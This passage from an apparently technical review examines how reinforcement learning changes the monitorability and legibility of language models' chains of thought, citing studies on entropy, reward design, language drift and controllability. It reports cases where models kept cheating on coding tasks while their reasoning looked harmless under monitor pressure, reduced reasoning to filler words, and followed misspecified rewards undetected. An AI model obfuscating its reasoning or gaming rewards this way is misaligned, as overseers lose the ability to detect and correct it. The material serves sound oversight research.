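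The narrower runs may have levelled off because they ran out of new questions. Xiong and colleagues used 5,000 mathematics questions and processed 128 per step, so the model saw each question about 20 times in 800 steps. The combined run had 18,600 questions, and the model saw each one between five and six times. It also covered more subjects, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that this diversity becomes more valuable as training goes on. Their comparison can't separate the effect of more questions from that of more varied ones.

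Monitorability also did not rise early in every run. Training Qwen3-4B on science slightly reduced its monitorability on science tests and significantly reduced it on code and sandbagging tests. Task performance improved in most runs, but it correlated only weakly with monitorability, and the correlation was positive for some models and subjects and negative for others. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on instruction following alone made it easier to monitor but substantially worse at its tasks.

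Instruction-following data helped even when it came late. In one experiment, Xiong and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data and then for 600 steps on instruction following alone. They compared the best average g-mean² from each run:

| Model | Without instruction following | All four kinds together | Instruction following added late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.542 | 0.633 | 0.639 |
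| 1.5B distilled model | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.566 |

The run with the late addition lasted 1,200 steps in total, against 800 for the others, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, the rise suggests that monitorability can start increasing again when the data changes, even after hundreds of steps. A plateau may therefore mean only that the model has learned what it can from a particular set of questions, and not that RL has finished changing the reasoning. If a change of data can improve monitorability late in a run, another could presumably reduce it.

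Xiong and colleagues were following up earlier reports of the same pattern, including one from the AI company Anthropic. They say that *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning improved early in RL and then plateaued or regressed. That work also used hints, so its agreement with the later results is weak evidence that the pattern holds for other measures.

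Evidence from tests that compare the reasoning with a known solution is less favourable. *FaithRL* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions that require several linked facts, and used a language model to check each sentence of the reasoning against a reference solution. Ordinary GRPO did not meaningfully improve the share of faithful steps. This check is closer to form adherence than a hint test is, and it showed no early rise. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports a more positive result: a 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning became more consistent with a causal structure after supervised training and GRPO. However, comparing models before and after RL can't show when the improvement occurred.

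### Why falling entropy would front-load change

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible continuations. If two continuations are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats. With a 90/10 split it is 0.33, and with a 99/1 split it is 0.06. RL often reduces entropy quickly because it shifts probability toward the continuations that have earned rewards.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked entropy and task performance in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each run lasted 2,400 updates and had no KL penalty. On average, the first 200 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. The first 800 accounted for 94% and 93%, so the remaining two-thirds of training added little to either.

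Performance R and entropy H followed a simple curve:

R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted performance over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. When entropy reaches zero, the model has no alternatives left to sample, and the predicted performance is b − a. RL can only select among the traces that a model produces, so it can change little once nearly all of them look alike.

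They also worked out why the loss is fastest at the start. For a small update with learning rate η, in a simplified model where every choice has its own adjustable score:

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov( ln π(a), π(a) · A(a) )

Here π(a) is the probability of a choice and A(a) is its advantage. If the model's common choices are also its successful ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If a rare choice does better than a common one, entropy tends to rise. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance was large at first and then settled at a lower, still positive level, so entropy dropped fast and then kept falling slowly.

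This slowdown can be strong. Suppose a model chooses between two ways of reasoning and uses the more successful one with probability p. If the difference in their success rates stays constant, exact gradient updates increase p at a rate proportional to [p(1 − p)]². At 90%, p grows only 13% as fast as at 50%, and moving from 90% to 99% takes about seven times as many updates as moving from 50% to 90%. GRPO's rescaling of rewards reduces the slowdown but doesn't remove it.

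The groups also become less useful as the model improves. When a model succeeds on a question 90% of the time, about 19% of groups of 16 traces are entirely correct, and the model learns nothing from them. At a 99% success rate, that share rises to about 85%. Unless the developers add harder questions, more of each later step is wasted.

But the same calculation predicts that a firmly taught habit will change slowly at first. Suppose supervised training has left a model planning in 99% of its traces, and skipping the plan would work better. Falling from 99% to 90% then takes seven times as many updates as falling from 90% to 50%. The model rarely skips the plan, so RL has few chances to reward skipping it. The entropy account therefore predicts early change in whatever the supervised examples left open, such as the choice between two common methods, and late change in the habits they taught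 most thoroughly. A run could look settled on most measures before the model began to plan less often.

Cui and colleagues studied runs that started from base models without a supervised reasoning stage, so those runs can't show whether most drift from a supervised form comes early. They show only when entropy fell and performance rose.

An early plateau is also not inevitable. Cui and colleagues note that other teams have seen different entropy patterns and that their own curve may not be universal. They also found that a small fraction of tokens had extremely high covariance and caused much of the collapse. When they restrained the updates on those tokens, the models kept more entropy, responses continued to lengthen, and average scores rose by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

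Jin, Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They added a term to the training objective that held entropy near its initial level. Accuracy on a competition mathematics test kept improving and overtook an ordinary run's, which had risen sharply and then stalled. Raising the upper clipping limit, which lets rare but successful tokens gain probability faster, also kept entropy from collapsing and even increased it. A long run with such settings could keep changing well past the point where the runs in the earlier study levelled off, but whether its reasoning would drift further from the supervised form is untested.

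### Whether the model relies on the clearer reasoning

Xiong and colleagues link the drop in entropy to monitorability. In most of their tests, checkpoints with lower entropy were easier to monitor, and on one set of medical questions the correlation between entropy and monitorability was −0.82 for the smaller model. They suggest that RL narrows the model's range of reasoning patterns, which makes its reasoning easier for a monitor to follow.

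Their experiment on difficulty fits this explanation. They trained the smaller model for 400 steps on mathematics questions it usually got right, and separately on questions it usually got wrong. Average g-mean² was 0.39 after training on the easy questions and 0.21 after training on the hard ones. They think correct answers to the hard questions were too rare for RL to narrow the model's output.

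The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Entropy tends to fall and monitorability tends to rise during training, so the two would be correlated across checkpoints even if neither affected the other. The results on data also count against low entropy as the main cause of monitorability. Jin and colleagues found that less varied training data made entropy collapse further, so if low entropy were the main cause, Xiong and colleagues should have seen the largest gains from narrow data. They found that training on science or mathematics alone produced smaller gains than training on everything. The two teams used different models and data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

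A chain of thought can become clearer without having more influence on the answer. Xiong and colleagues examined attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text. As monitorability rose, the reasoning and the answer both tended to draw more on the question, while the answer often drew less on the reasoning. They conclude that the gains in monitorability came mainly from lower entropy and closer attention to the question, with no increase in reliance on the reasoning.

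Because the testers put their hints in the question, a model that attends more closely to the question may mention the hints more often. Its score would improve even if its reasoning had no more effect on the answer than before. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability". A higher score would also be compatible with erosion, since a model can keep writing out a plan after the plan has stopped affecting its answer.

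Their own check complicates this, however. They altered the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and tested whether the model's answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, scores on this test correlated strongly with g-mean² on most tasks, so the checkpoints that were easier to monitor also tended to depend more on their reasoning. The relationship was less consistent for the smaller model. Changing the reasoning tests causal importance more directly than measuring attention does, so the case against greater reliance is rather weak for Qwen3-4B.

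### How much of the plateau comes from the measurement

Measuring late gains from the early peak can exaggerate the difference between the two phases. Suppose true monitorability stayed level after the first few steps, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of six early measurements would be about 0.025 too high on average. Comparing it with a late average or final score would show a false loss of about 0.025, but if the late figure were the best of ten measurements, the errors would roughly cancel out. The loss of 0.04 on mathematics is larger than this example would produce, but a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between the phases could easily come from the method.

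The effect of length is also unresolved. Guan and colleagues found that monitorability rose with the length of the reasoning, but Xiong and colleagues found that it fell when they raised the limit on response length during training. After 400 steps on mathematics, the smaller model's average g-mean² was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192, although the longer limit gave slightly better task performance. Xiong and colleagues suggest that extra room encourages diffuse or repetitive reasoning. The two results don't strictly conflict, because a higher limit during training is different from a longer chain on a given question. But they mean that length could inflate or hide a change in how informative each step is. A fairer test would compare early and late checkpoints on traces of similar length.

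Eight hundred steps is also short compared with R1-Zero's training, which ran for 13 times as many. R1-Zero used only a quarter as many traces per step, but it still produced more than three times as many in total. A slow loss, or one that begins only after the model has mastered its easier questions, might not show up in the shorter run.

The smaller model's starting point might also have made a plateau more likely. Its supervised examples came from DeepSeek-R1, which had already been through extensive RL, so they probably contained few habits that an outcome reward would discourage. A planning layout written by people could include many more steps that the model doesn't need, and RL might take much longer to remove them.

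## The case that the reward matters more than the length of training

On the third view, what a run rewards matters more than how long it lasts. Each update pushes the reasoning toward whatever earns more reward, and a longer run adds more updates. Thousands of steps should therefore do little harm to the taught form unless something in the reward works against it, in which case the damage grows with every step. The two frontier runs at OpenAI fit this view. Guan and colleagues report that the company put no direct pressure on the style or content of the reasoning, and that average monitorability did not decline overall.

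### Pressure multiplied by time

Suppose traces with a plan earn slightly less reward, on average, than traces without one. If a model only chooses between the two and follows the exact gradient, the speed of change at any given mix of traces is proportional to the gap in reward. Falling from 90% planned traces to 50% then takes ten times as many updates with a gap of 0.01 as with a gap of 0.1. If there is no gap, only noise changes the mix.

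*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes the same proportionality. Suppose the standard deviation in reward due to the reasoning text is one ten-thousandth of the total standard deviation in reward. The reviewer estimates that training on N traces would then change the text about as much as training on N/10,000 traces in which the text determined the whole reward. This rule assumes plain policy gradients and a small learning rate. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against it but adds that frontier developers probably know much more.

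A KL penalty limits how far the policy can drift from its reference. Suppose planned traces earn 0.01 less reward than unplanned ones and start at 90% of the total. At the ideal optimum, DeepSeekMath's coefficient lowers their share only to 87.5%, however long the run, while R1's much smaller coefficient lowers it to less than 0.1%. Duration therefore matters most when the penalty is weak or absent, or when developers keep replacing the reference policy, as R1's did.

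### Rewards that conflict with the reasoning

In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) propose a way to predict from the reward alone whether training will make reasoning harder to monitor. They split the reward into two parts. The output reward depends only on the final output, so it shapes the computation the model does in its chain of thought. The text reward depends only on the words of the chain of thought. They assume the reasoning starts out transparent, because current models usually write down the critical steps when they solve hard problems.

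| Relation between the two rewards | What it means | Example of a text reward | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | No high-scoring text can describe the computation that the output requires | A penalty for mentioning a cheat that the output reward still pays for | Monitorability falls |
| Independent ("orthogonal") | Some text can score well and still describe the computation | A bonus for writing in capitals | No effect |
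| Aligned | Writing high-scoring text makes the model do computation that improves its output | Marks for sound steps in a derivation | Monitorability stays high or improves |

One test was a coin-flip task, in which the model has to track a coin through a series of flips and report its final state. For a coin that starts heads up and turns over three times, an ordinary trace might read "Heads. Flip: tails. Flip: heads. Flip: tails." The monitor looks for reasoning about a coin. Under a strict length penalty, the model still has to track the state to get the answer right, but it no longer has room to name what it is tracking, and something like "0 1 0 1" would be enough. In the experiment, the penalty led the model to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was reasoning about.

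The second task was to plant a backdoor in code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about it. Kaufmann and colleagues tried various pairs of rewards on each task, using both RL and a variant in which the model learns from feedback in its prompt. As they had predicted, monitorability fell sharply under the conflicting pairs and stayed high under the independent and aligned ones.

The conflicting rewards were also significantly harder to optimise. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to the models' strong bias towards transparent reasoning, which only strong pressure overcomes. They think it helps explain why models in some earlier experiments did not learn to hide their reasoning even though the reward favoured it. This makes short experiments less reassuring, because if a conflicting reward takes a long time to have an effect, a run of a few hundred steps could miss serious harm that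 would appear after several thousand.

The classification is also better at predicting whether reasoning stays monitorable than whether it keeps a taught form. Suppose a developer rewards reasoning that fits on one line. For the pen problem, "Three full packs make 18, plus 1 is 19" fits on a line and describes the calculation faithfully, so the reward is independent in Kaufmann and colleagues' sense. But the line omits the plan that the supervised examples taught. To predict whether the taught form will erode, a developer would have to ask whether high-scoring text can still contain every approved step, which is a stricter condition.

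### The same pressure at different strengths

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied a text reward of the conflicting type by making a chain-of-thought monitor's verdict part of a coding model's reward. With a small amount of optimisation, the model became more capable and cheated no more than it did without the monitor. With much more optimisation, it kept cheating while its reasoning looked harmless.

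The type of reward was the same early and late in training, and only the amount of optimisation differed. This supports the idea that longer training multiplies the pressure from the reward, but counts against the view that the reward alone determines the outcome. A developer who stopped early would have concluded that adding the monitor was safe.

OpenAI saw another delayed effect when it deliberately rewarded obscure reasoning in a model the size of o4-mini. Monitorability dropped at first mainly because the chains of thought became drastically shorter, and for a while monitorability per token even rose. Partway through the run their length stabilised, so a developer who tracked only length would have thought the change was over. But monitorability kept falling, and some chains came to consist of a single filler word. A one-word chain cannot contain a plan, so any taught steps had certainly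 gone by then.

Guan and colleagues also describe a run with narrower pressure, against reasoning about three topics. It reduced monitorability on only one of 13 evaluations. They suspect the effect was small because the topics seldom came up in the training data. If so, a text reward can do little until the model produces the text it targets. They ran no broad sweeps and make no strong claims from either run.

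Rewards can also make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) took three models whose reasoning had become less informative through training. They trained the models further to increase the mutual information between reasoning and output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability. Further training therefore does not have to reduce monitorability, even in a model that has already drifted.

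### Taught reasoning under an outcome reward

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of this view so far. Unlike the experiments above, theirs first taught models a form of reasoning and then rewarded only the answer. They used versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, all of which had been trained to follow instructions but had not had RLVR. The 40 tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles that includes geometry, ciphers and small sudokus.

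They first trained without worked examples. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the answer. Tasks that scored high before training tended to score high afterwards (the rank correlation was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency).

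Causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The pattern was similar on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, where accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

At the other extreme, Llama's reasoning on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, ended up as the phrase "reasoning process here", the prompt's placeholder for where the reasoning should go. The reward depended only on the answer, so it didn't penalise longer or clearer text, but it also gave the model no reason to keep its reasoning.

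For the second experiment, Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended close to zero. They asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to write step-by-step solutions as if teaching a student. They then fine-tuned the smaller model on the reasoning without the answers and continued with ordinary RLVR. The scores at the end of RLVR are approximate averages across the eight tasks.

| Worked traces before RLVR | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
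|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

During RLVR, both scores roughly halved without worked traces but rose with them. Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without the traces and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also kept most of its gains from supervised training or improved on them.

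One published trace, from a model solving a matrix puzzle after training with 64 examples and RLVR, still has numbered steps and includes the matrix as it changes. In earlier runs without supervision, the reasoning on this task had shrunk to a vague plan. A single trace isn't enough to tell how often the layout survived, and neither score measures this.

So an outcome reward can preserve taught reasoning and even strengthen it. But here the reasoning evidently helped, since accuracy was higher with it, so the reward favoured it. The experiment doesn't show what would happen to approved steps that make no difference to the answer. The runs were also short. One pass through 20,000 examples in batches of 128 takes about 156 steps, which is about 1.5% of the length of R1-Zero's training.

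Yu and colleagues also tried changing the reward without using worked examples, by adding each trace's causal importance or sufficiency score to its accuracy reward. Raising one score generally raised the other, and accuracy ended up close to that of ordinary RLVR. To check that the models weren't just copying the question into their reasoning, they repeated the sufficiency test with paraphrases of the question removed, and the gains remained. However, the wording became less varied. The reasoning went in opposite directions even though the models, tasks and amount of training were much the same, which is good evidence that the reward matters.

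The first experiment is harder to reconcile with the claim that no pressure means little harm. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their framework mainly to cases where the chain of thought carries computation that the model needs. Many of the ReasoningGym tasks evidently did not need it, because models trained to answer directly did about as well on the tasks with the lowest scores. The claim may hold for problems that the model cannot solve without a chain of thought. But developers usually teach a planning layout for easy problems too, where an outcome reward does nothing to preserve it.

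### An outcome reward that contradicts the task

An outcome reward can also do harm when it is wrong. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, left the reasoning text out of the reward and deliberately rewarded the wrong outputs. They used three tasks:

- **Word limit.** The prompt set a maximum length, but the model earned reward only if its answer exceeded it.
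- **Judging.** The model scored two answers that people had rated equally, and earned more for favouring the one written by Google's Gemini over the one written by Anthropic's Claude.
- **Coding.** The model earned reward for passing some of the tests but not all of them.

They trained two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA, for 120 steps on the word limit, 250 on judging and 800 on coding. Models trained with the wrong reward produced the wrong behaviour at least 93% of the time on the first two tasks and at least 59% of the time on coding. Control models trained with a correct reward never did so on the first two tasks and did so at most 15% of the time on coding.

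A monitor that read only the prompt and the reasoning flagged 18% of the bad outputs. Average g-mean² was 0.13, below the 0.25 that a coin-flipping monitor would score in the simple case. In the word-limit task, some answers were three times the limit even though the reasoning was mainly about staying within it.

This is a less clear case of erosion than it first appears, because part of the plan still guided the answer even though the stated limit did not. When Yan and Hewitt gave the same chains of thought to the original, untrained model, it often overran the limit as well. The chains listed so many topics to cover that a long answer followed naturally.

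The coding runs also complicate this view, because the same reward and number of steps could leave detailed reasoning or almost none. Across runs that differed only in their random seeds, the reasoning of the two gpt-oss models sometimes stayed long and included a draft of the program, which a monitor could check, and sometimes shrank to short phrases such as "Output code". For the smaller gpt-oss model, g-mean² averaged 0.27 across three seeds, with a spread of 0.27.

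The study shows that harm can arise without pressure on the reasoning text. The models mostly reasoned about what the prompt asked for, and training changed what they then produced. Monitorability stayed low while the bad behaviour became more common, so the study doesn't show a steady decline from a high score.

Yan and Hewitt found a partial remedy, which supports the idea that what the model learns during training matters. They had another model infer and describe what the reward favoured, using samples from the first run. They then repeated the training with that description in half the prompts, and trained the model to produce the resulting reasoning without the description. The monitor then caught 85% of the bad outputs, and average g-mean² rose to 0.37. The method also caused more false alarms, especially for correctly trained models on the judging task.

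### Pressure that nobody intended

This view is most useful to a developer who can keep the reward from putting pressure on the reasoning text. That is hard in practice, and some kinds of pressure get stronger as training goes on.

A length penalty is the obvious example. Suppose all four traces for the pen problem are right, and the planned, skipping, detour and shorthand versions have 40, 30, 35 and 15 tokens. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the rewards are 0.960, 0.970, 0.965 and 0.985, and the GRPO advantages are −1.07, 0, −0.53 and +1.60. A penalty one tenth as large gives exactly the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. So when every answer in a group is right, length alone determines the advantages, even if the developers meant it to have only a small influence.

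Such groups become more common as the model improves, so a penalty that hardly affected early updates can dominate later ones. Developers can avoid this by leaving out the division, as Yan and Hewitt did, or by dropping questions that every trace gets right.

A context limit can have a similar effect without any explicit penalty, because a trace that runs out of room before reaching an answer earns no reward. This pushes a model to write less only when its traces approach the limit, which may happen partway through training if they grow, as R1-Zero's did. Writing out a full plan then risks losing the reward, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

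Rewarding or penalizing the final answer can also change the reasoning. Guan and colleagues describe the boundary between the two as porous. One reason is that the same network writes both, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. Another is that the update gives the reasoning tokens credit or blame for whatever follows them.

For example, suppose a grader takes 0.2 off final answers that restate the plan, because users find them long-winded. If the model restates its plan in 40% of answers that follow planned reasoning and in 5% of the others, planned traces lose an average of 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.07 more reward than the others. Even though the grader doesn't score the reasoning, this penalty on planning is seven times the 0.01 reward gap that practically eliminated planning under R1's KL coefficient.

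How much this happens in commercial models is uncertain. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* includes one researcher's informed guess that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He thinks most of the difference comes from training that in effect optimises against the chain of thought, because the models don't strongly distinguish between their reasoning and their output.

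Developers have also graded reasoning by mistake. The same article reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models. OpenAI found that it had exposed reasoning to graders in some of its runs, including 1.5% of the traces for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

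OpenAI concluded that its error was unlikely to have done substantial harm. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. The company also deliberately applied pressure to the reasoning in several experiments. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, yet the pressure did not change the properties OpenAI examined. This is good evidence that weak pressure can be harmless at considerable scale.

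Redwood Research mostly agreed, but pointed out that the tests could have missed a small effect on the graders, which could add up over a very large run. The reviewer supposed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of it, and seeing it changed their scores 1% of the time, the pressure would have acted on 1.5 billion tokens. That is about nine times as many reasoning tokens as each RLVR run by Yu and colleagues could have produced, which was at most about 164 million, from 160,000 traces of up to 1,024 tokens each.

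The reviewer also expects different properties of the reasoning to change at different speeds, so a rarer property could be lost while the monitorability score stays stable. A taught planning step could be one such property, though nobody has tested this. The view may be right that a long run without pressure does little harm, at least on problems that need written reasoning. But as runs grow longer and larger, weaker stray pressures can matter, and it becomes harder for a developer to show that there are none.

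## The case that the largest runs lose what smaller runs keep

Most controlled experiments on drift use small models or short runs, because large ones cost too much to repeat. According to the fourth view, these experiments are a poor guide to frontier training, because outcome rewards pull reasoning away from ordinary language, but the change becomes serious only with far more RL compute than an academic group can afford. If so, a taught plan could persist in every published experiment and still disappear from a commercial model.

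### Why more outcome training might change the language

Korbak, Balesni and 39 other researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, raised this concern in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They pointed out that in earlier training methods, nearly all the pressure on a model came from text that people had written or judged. This is no longer true with outcome rewards, and there may be nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable. They thought this would matter especially if developers greatly increased the compute used for RL.

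They also gave two reasons why readable reasoning might last. First, a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models, can do only a limited number of computing steps in sequence before it writes the next token. Longer computations have to pass through the text, so on hard enough problems the model needs to write something down. Second, pretraining on human text gives the model a strong tendency to use words as people do.

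Neither reason does much to preserve a taught plan. On easy problems the model follows the plan only out of habit, and on harder ones it could record its intermediate results in shorthand or in a different order from the one it learned.

The paper was a forecast, and the older research it cited on drift from legible English involved much simpler systems. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, have since tried to put the concern on a mathematical footing. For a given prompt, they define language drift as the KL distance from human writing to the model's output:

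language drift = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / π(y) )

Here y is a chain of thought together with its answer, P(y) is the probability that a person would write it, and π(y) is the probability that the model would. They average the result over prompts. They prove that supervised fine-tuning keeps language drift below a fixed limit, while an outcome reward sets no limit, and that for any cap on language drift, a looser cap would allow a higher reward. They conclude that developers can't constrain language drift without giving up some performance.

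This conclusion depends heavily on how language drift is defined. Suppose people get the pen problem right in 90% of attempts and slip in the other 10%, and a model writes exactly as they do except that it slips less often. Its language drift is about 1.1 nats if it slips once in a million attempts, 2.4 nats if it slips once in a trillion, and infinite if it never slips, even though all its reasoning is still in ordinary language. If the two distributions are swapped, as in the usual KL penalty, the drift of the model that never slips is only 0.11 nats.

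Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but reply that people mostly write wrong reasoning on frontier problems, so a model that kept this reasoning but gave right answers must be using the words in a new sense. But the model could instead write the correct reasoning that people occasionally produce. If people solve a problem once in a thousand attempts, a model that always writes one of their solutions, with every word used in its ordinary sense, is 6.9 nats away from them in the usual order.

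The proof about outcome rewards also shows only that a model's language can drift without limit under such rewards, not that it will. It covers any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and does not address which of these sequences gradient updates would produce.

In their experiments, RLVR changed the model's language more than supervised fine-tuning did when a task required behaviour that the starting model could not already produce. Runs that started from the same model and data also developed different language patterns, which could make it hard for one model to monitor another. In one of their examples, a model with only 1 billion parameters confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog.

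If they are right, the change depends on whether the problems are too hard for the starting model. Large runs would then be riskier mainly because they include more such problems, and a small run on hard enough problems should show the same change.

### Mixed languages and unreadable passages

The language mixing in R1-Zero is probably the most cited example of reasoning that became less readable under an outcome reward. It is weak evidence about taught reasoning, because R1-Zero had no supervised form to lose and its base model had learned both English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller add that bilingual people also switch languages mid-conversation, so mixing may not count as a departure from human language.

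In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same cold-start examples as R1 and trained it with RL, once with a reward for keeping to one language and once without. Language consistency gradually deteriorated as training went on without the reward, but stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

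This is one of the few cases in which researchers trained a model on examples of reasoning and then found that a measure of form declined throughout an RL run. The measure is a crude proxy for legibility, and a trace can switch languages while keeping every step of its plan. The result supports the idea that more training brings more drift, but it counts against the idea that only the largest runs are affected, since R1 is almost a hundred times the size of this model.

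Smaller models can lose a required language even faster. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) translated grade-school mathematics problems into five languages and used GRPO to train models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Between steps 100 and 250, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model switched abruptly from reasoning in Ukrainian to reasoning in English, and its accuracy jumped over the same period. The share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 83% at the start to 0.3% by the end.

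The harder the problems, the stronger this effect was. The same researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Korean problems, with these results on the grade-school test:

| Training problems | Updates | Korean words in the output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school only | 1,000 | 94.3% | 42.3% |
| Grade-school only | 2,000 | 94.0% | 43.1% |
| Grade-school and harder | 2,000 | 14.5% | 47.5% |

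Doubling the number of updates made almost no difference, while adding harder problems removed most of the Korean. On a more difficult test, accuracy after 2,000 updates was 46.7% with the harder problems and 27.1% without them. The model evidently reasoned better in English, and the harder problems increased the benefit of switching. In the Ukrainian run, a reward for staying in the right language almost completely prevented the switch but reduced accuracy modestly.

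These models moved towards English, the language they knew best, so an English-speaking reader would find the later traces easier to follow. The experiments therefore show models losing a requested form, not their reasoning becoming unintelligible. This loss can happen within a few hundred steps in a very small model if the alternative has a large enough advantage.

*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in a model that had learned a chain of thought from examples before RL. The model had to draw a box around the right object in an image, and the reward depended only on how well the box matched the correct one. After 500 steps, the share of cases in which the model drew the right box but named the wrong category of object had risen from 4.01% to 4.98%, a statistically significant change over 10,000 test cases. This measures whether the reasoning agrees with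 the answer, which is closer to causal importance than to legibility. If the mismatch kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 14% after 5,000 steps, but a single 500-step interval can't show whether it would.

Small runs could still miss changes that appear late. R1-Zero almost never used the word "wait" to reconsider its work early in training. It did so occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more often after step 8,000. An 800-step experiment would have missed this habit. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum trace length at step 8,200, so longer training may not be the only reason for the late increase. R1-Zero also added this habit during training, so its late arrival doesn't show that a taught step would disappear equally late.

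Some frontier models write passages that people can't understand. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose (2025) found such passages in otherwise valid reasoning, and removing them considerably reduced performance, so the apparent nonsense was useful to the model. Sullivan and Koller also reproduce an extract that the evaluation group METR found in GPT-5's reasoning, in which "Ear illusions" appears among broken fragments, shortly before a line about the final code steps.

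If the nonsense carries information, a model's reasoning can become unreadable and still play a causal role in its answers. These observations come from finished models, so they show that unreadable reasoning exists after large-scale outcome training but not how much training it took.

Comparisons between models also show no simple relationship between capability and legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful the reasoning of 12 open models was to weaker ones. They gave a weak model the start of a reasoning trace, let it continue, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. Traces from more accurate models tended to be slightly less useful, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th for usefulness.

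Yet Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for the third-highest accuracy, came first and third. A correlation calculated from the overall rankings of the 12 models is only about −0.17, too weak to mean much with so few models. The models also differ in size, data and training methods, so the comparison provides little evidence about RL compute.

### The reversal in controllability

Frontier developers have better evidence about scale, but much of it concerns controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain words.

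OpenAI tested whether 13 reasoning models would follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, and no frontier model did so more than 15.4% of the time. The models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but scores fell with longer reasoning and with more RL. The score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open 7-billion-parameter model, fell more than tenfold over the course of RL.

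Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning appeared easier to manipulate than that of its predecessors, although the earlier pattern had suggested that further RL would have the opposite effect. In the system card's comparison of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of traces, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.

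Matching the traces by length matters because long chains are harder to control and Astra tends to write short ones. For the same reason, the 60.9% is not directly comparable with the earlier maximum of 15.4%. But the rise from Sol to Astra is large in both tests, and it appeared across all the datasets and instruction types OpenAI examined.

OpenAI also found that Astra's controllability increased during RL, unlike that of previous models. This is some of the most direct evidence for the fourth view, since it comes from within the training of one very large model, but it doesn't establish that the amount of RL caused the reversal. OLMo's training covered only mathematics, and rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems does little to preserve a model's ability to follow instructions about style. A frontier model's RL covers far more kinds of task, some of which may reward following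 instructions closely. Controllability could therefore have moved in opposite directions in the two runs because they rewarded different things.

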